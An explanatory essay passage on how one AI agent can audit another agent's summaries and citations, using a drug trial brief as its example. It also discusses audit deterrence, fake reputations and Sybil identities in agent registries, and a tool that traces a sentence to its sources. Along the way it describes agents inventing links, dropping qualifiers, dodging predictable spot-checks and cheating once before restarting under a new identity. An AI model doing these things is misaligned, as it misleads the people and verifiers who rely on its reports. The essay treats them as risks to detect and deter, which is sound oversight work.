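In a long text, the chance that a given number of checks will find a bad link hardly depends on the total number of links, so a few dozen checks are enough to expose an agent that often gets its links wrong. At the 15.9% error rate in Jeong's study, ten checks would find at least one bad citation 82% of the time.

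Sampling is much worse at finding a single lie. If one link out of 20 is false, C has to check 18 of them for a 90% chance of finding it. So C should always check the claims its decision depends on and sample the rest at random. C should choose the sample after B has signed the text and its links. If B knew the choice in advance, it could make those links accurate and invent the others.

If C checks 22 links and finds none false, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 13% of the links are false.

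The formula also assumes that C always recognizes a false link. In Zyskind's tests, models rejected 87% of wrong statements, and at that rate C would need 26 checks instead of 22. The same models rejected 6% of correct statements. If C made 22 checks on a text with no errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 75%. A single failed check is therefore a reason to read more of the source, but it isn't enough to reject the whole text.

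No number of checks on links would reveal that B left out the age limit.

### Running the checks on drug X

Suppose the brief makes three claims: P ran a trial with 400 patients, drug X cuts relapses by a quarter, and doctors should offer it to all patients. C could proceed as follows:

1. Verify the signatures. B's signature on the brief and A's on the summary are valid, and C finds no retraction of either. C now knows who issued each text.
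2. Resolve the links. The brief leads to A's summary, and the summary leads to P's notice. P's signature on the notice is valid, so the source is real.
3. Test the claims. With only three, C can check them all instead of taking a sample. The notice confirms the 400 patients. It reports a reduction of a quarter only for adults under 65, so the second claim fails a strict test. Nothing in the notice recommends the drug to anyone.
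4. Search the notice for qualifications that the brief lacks. C lists every limit in the notice on patients, dose, duration or certainty, and looks for each one in the brief. "Adults under 65" is missing, and so is the finding that the drug made no difference in older patients.
5. Count the original sources. There is one, P's notice, however many summaries stand between it and the brief.
6. Weigh the stakes against the cost of reading the notice itself.

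For the last step, let *q* be the chance that relying on the brief would lead C into a mistake that reading the source would prevent. Let *h* be the harm from that mistake and *c* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if:

*q* × *h* > *c*

If *q* is 5% and the source is a long trial report that costs $5 to process, C should read the report whenever a mistake would do more than $100 of harm. P's notice is one sentence long. Even if it cost a hundredth of a cent to read, C should read it whenever a mistake would do more than a fifth of a cent of harm.

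For drug X, C should therefore do this calculation first. It would then read the notice straight away and find the age limit without testing any links. The other steps are more useful when the sources are long, numerous or private, or when C wants to know whether to trust B again.

C should reject the recommendation for patients aged 65 and over. It can still use the notice, which reports one trial with a modest benefit in younger adults.

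### When audits deter

C's checks can also give B's operator a reason to be honest. Suppose the operator gains *G* from a false lineage, C's audits catch it with probability *p*, and the operator then loses *L*. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

*p* × *L* > *G*

For example, the operator might save $2 per brief by letting B invent one link in ten. If C checks ten links in every brief, *p* is 65%, and a penalty of just over $3 is enough. If C audits only one brief in 50, *p* falls to 1.3%, and the penalty must exceed about $150. A company with regular customers could easily lose more than that. The threat won't stop a model from inventing links by mistake, but it gives the operator a reason to fix the model.

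This fails if the operator can abandon B's key and start again under a new one, because it then loses at most the cost of replacing the identity and its reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public blockchain-based registry where AI agents can collect feedback. Faking an agent's reputation took a single feedback record, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. If a new reputation costs less than six cents, an operator that gains $2 from each false brief will keep cheating even if C catches it every time.

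One operator can also run many identities at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, which then vouch for one another. Another agent looking up the first agent's record would see praise from many parties that appear independent.

Even a reputation that took years to build may not be enough. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat once, take some of the value its clients have entrusted to it, and start again. In simplified notation, its immediate payoff from cheating is:

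(*θ* − *s*) × *v* − *r*

Here *v* is the value entrusted to the agent, *θ* is the share it can take, *s* is the share it has deposited and would lose by cheating, and *r* is the cost of starting again. An honest agent earns a fee on *v* and keeps its reputation. A better reputation brings in more business, which raises *v* and makes both honesty and cheating more profitable.

Suppose the agent can take half of what it handles, earns a 5% fee, and pays nothing to restart. With $10,000 in its care, it could take $5,000 or earn $500. A deposit of 45%, or $4,500, would remove the immediate advantage of cheating if tying up the money and doing the work cost nothing. In practice, larger deposits also make honest work more expensive. The model fits agents that handle money better than agents that write summaries, but the temptation is similar, because someone selling drug X would pay more for a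 false summary from an agent that doctors trust.

*Anduin* (2026) lists deposits, credentials and proof-of-work, which requires heavy computation, as ways to make new identities harder to create. Using deposits for summaries would require someone to judge whether a lineage was false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal.

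C should probably keep its record of past errors under the operator's name as well as the agent's key, because an agent's own identity is a poor guide to its behaviour. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies, and that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. They cite figures that only 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

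### Reconstructing a lineage from outside the agent

Instead of relying on B's account, someone could infer the lineage by comparing B's inputs with its output. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, built a program that does this while running beside an agent. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or ask the model to cite anything. For each sentence the agent writes, the program works as follows:

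1. It compares the sentence with each input, using embeddings of the individual words. In each input, it looks for the stretch of text with the highest score, which is the average best match for the sentence's words multiplied by the square root of the stretch's length.
2. It computes an embedding for the whole sentence and one for each of these stretches, and measures how similar they are.
3. It names the input with the most similar stretch as the main source. The similarity also sets the confidence, and the program credits the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one example, it traced 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

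Hou and colleagues tested the program on answers by three models to ten questions. The program classified each sentence as coming mainly from the user's prompt, a web page or the model itself, and was right for 66% to 79% of sentences. In longer sessions assembled from the same cases, its accuracy was 55% to 63%. The test covered only types of source, so it doesn't show whether the program could distinguish P's notice from a press release about the same trial.

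Paraphrase is the main difficulty. Ordinary word matching failed almost completely, with an average similarity of about 0.05, compared with the threshold of about 0.51 used by plagiarism software. Embeddings worked better, but they can be too insensitive to changes. When the researchers replaced 75% of the words in a text at random, its embedding similarity fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. Embeddings may therefore also miss the loss of a qualifier such as "in adults under 65".

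The evidence is also thin. The labelled test set had only 71 sentences, all in Chinese, and a language model helped to label them. The program's confidence scores were weak indicators of which type of source was right. Hou and colleagues left security out of scope, so nobody knows how the program would perform against an agent that deliberately disguised its sources.

The program needs everything B received during the session, so C can't run it with only the brief. B's operator would have to run it or hand over the inputs, and could leave out the press release. Unless something independent of the operator records the inputs, the program is more useful to an honest operator looking for mistakes than to C.

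### Reputation, checks or the originals

C's operator could rely mainly on the signer's reputation. This takes little effort, works when the sources are private, and can cover omissions if someone has measured how often the signer leaves out important facts. It is reasonable for routine work by an operator that has something to lose. But C's operator can't tell from a good record whether this brief is sound.

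The operator could instead rely on checks of the content, which work equally well on a text from a stranger. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) takes this position, arguing that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, keep contradictions visible, and make verification efficient enough to do at scale. The ideal case is a formal proof, which a proof checker can verify no matter who wrote it. Nothing comparable exists for summaries, because someone has to judge what a sentence means and which omissions matter.

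The strictest policy is to refuse summaries for high-stakes decisions and read the originals. American courts are less strict. Under *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit a summary as evidence of what a large body of records contains if it can't conveniently examine them in court. The records themselves must be admissible. The party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place, and the court may order that party to produce them in court.

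C's operator could adopt a similar rule and let C act on a summary in a serious matter only if every source the summary names is available. But C has no opponent looking for mistakes in the summary, as there would be in a court case, so access to the sources would change nothing unless the operator assigned someone to look at them.

For drug X, C loses almost nothing by refusing to rely on the brief, because the notice is so short. If the source were 10,000 pages of hospital records, refusing all summaries could leave C with nothing usable in time. C would then do better to accept a summary on Rule 1006's terms, with a reviewer who has access to the records and a reason to look for what the summary left out.
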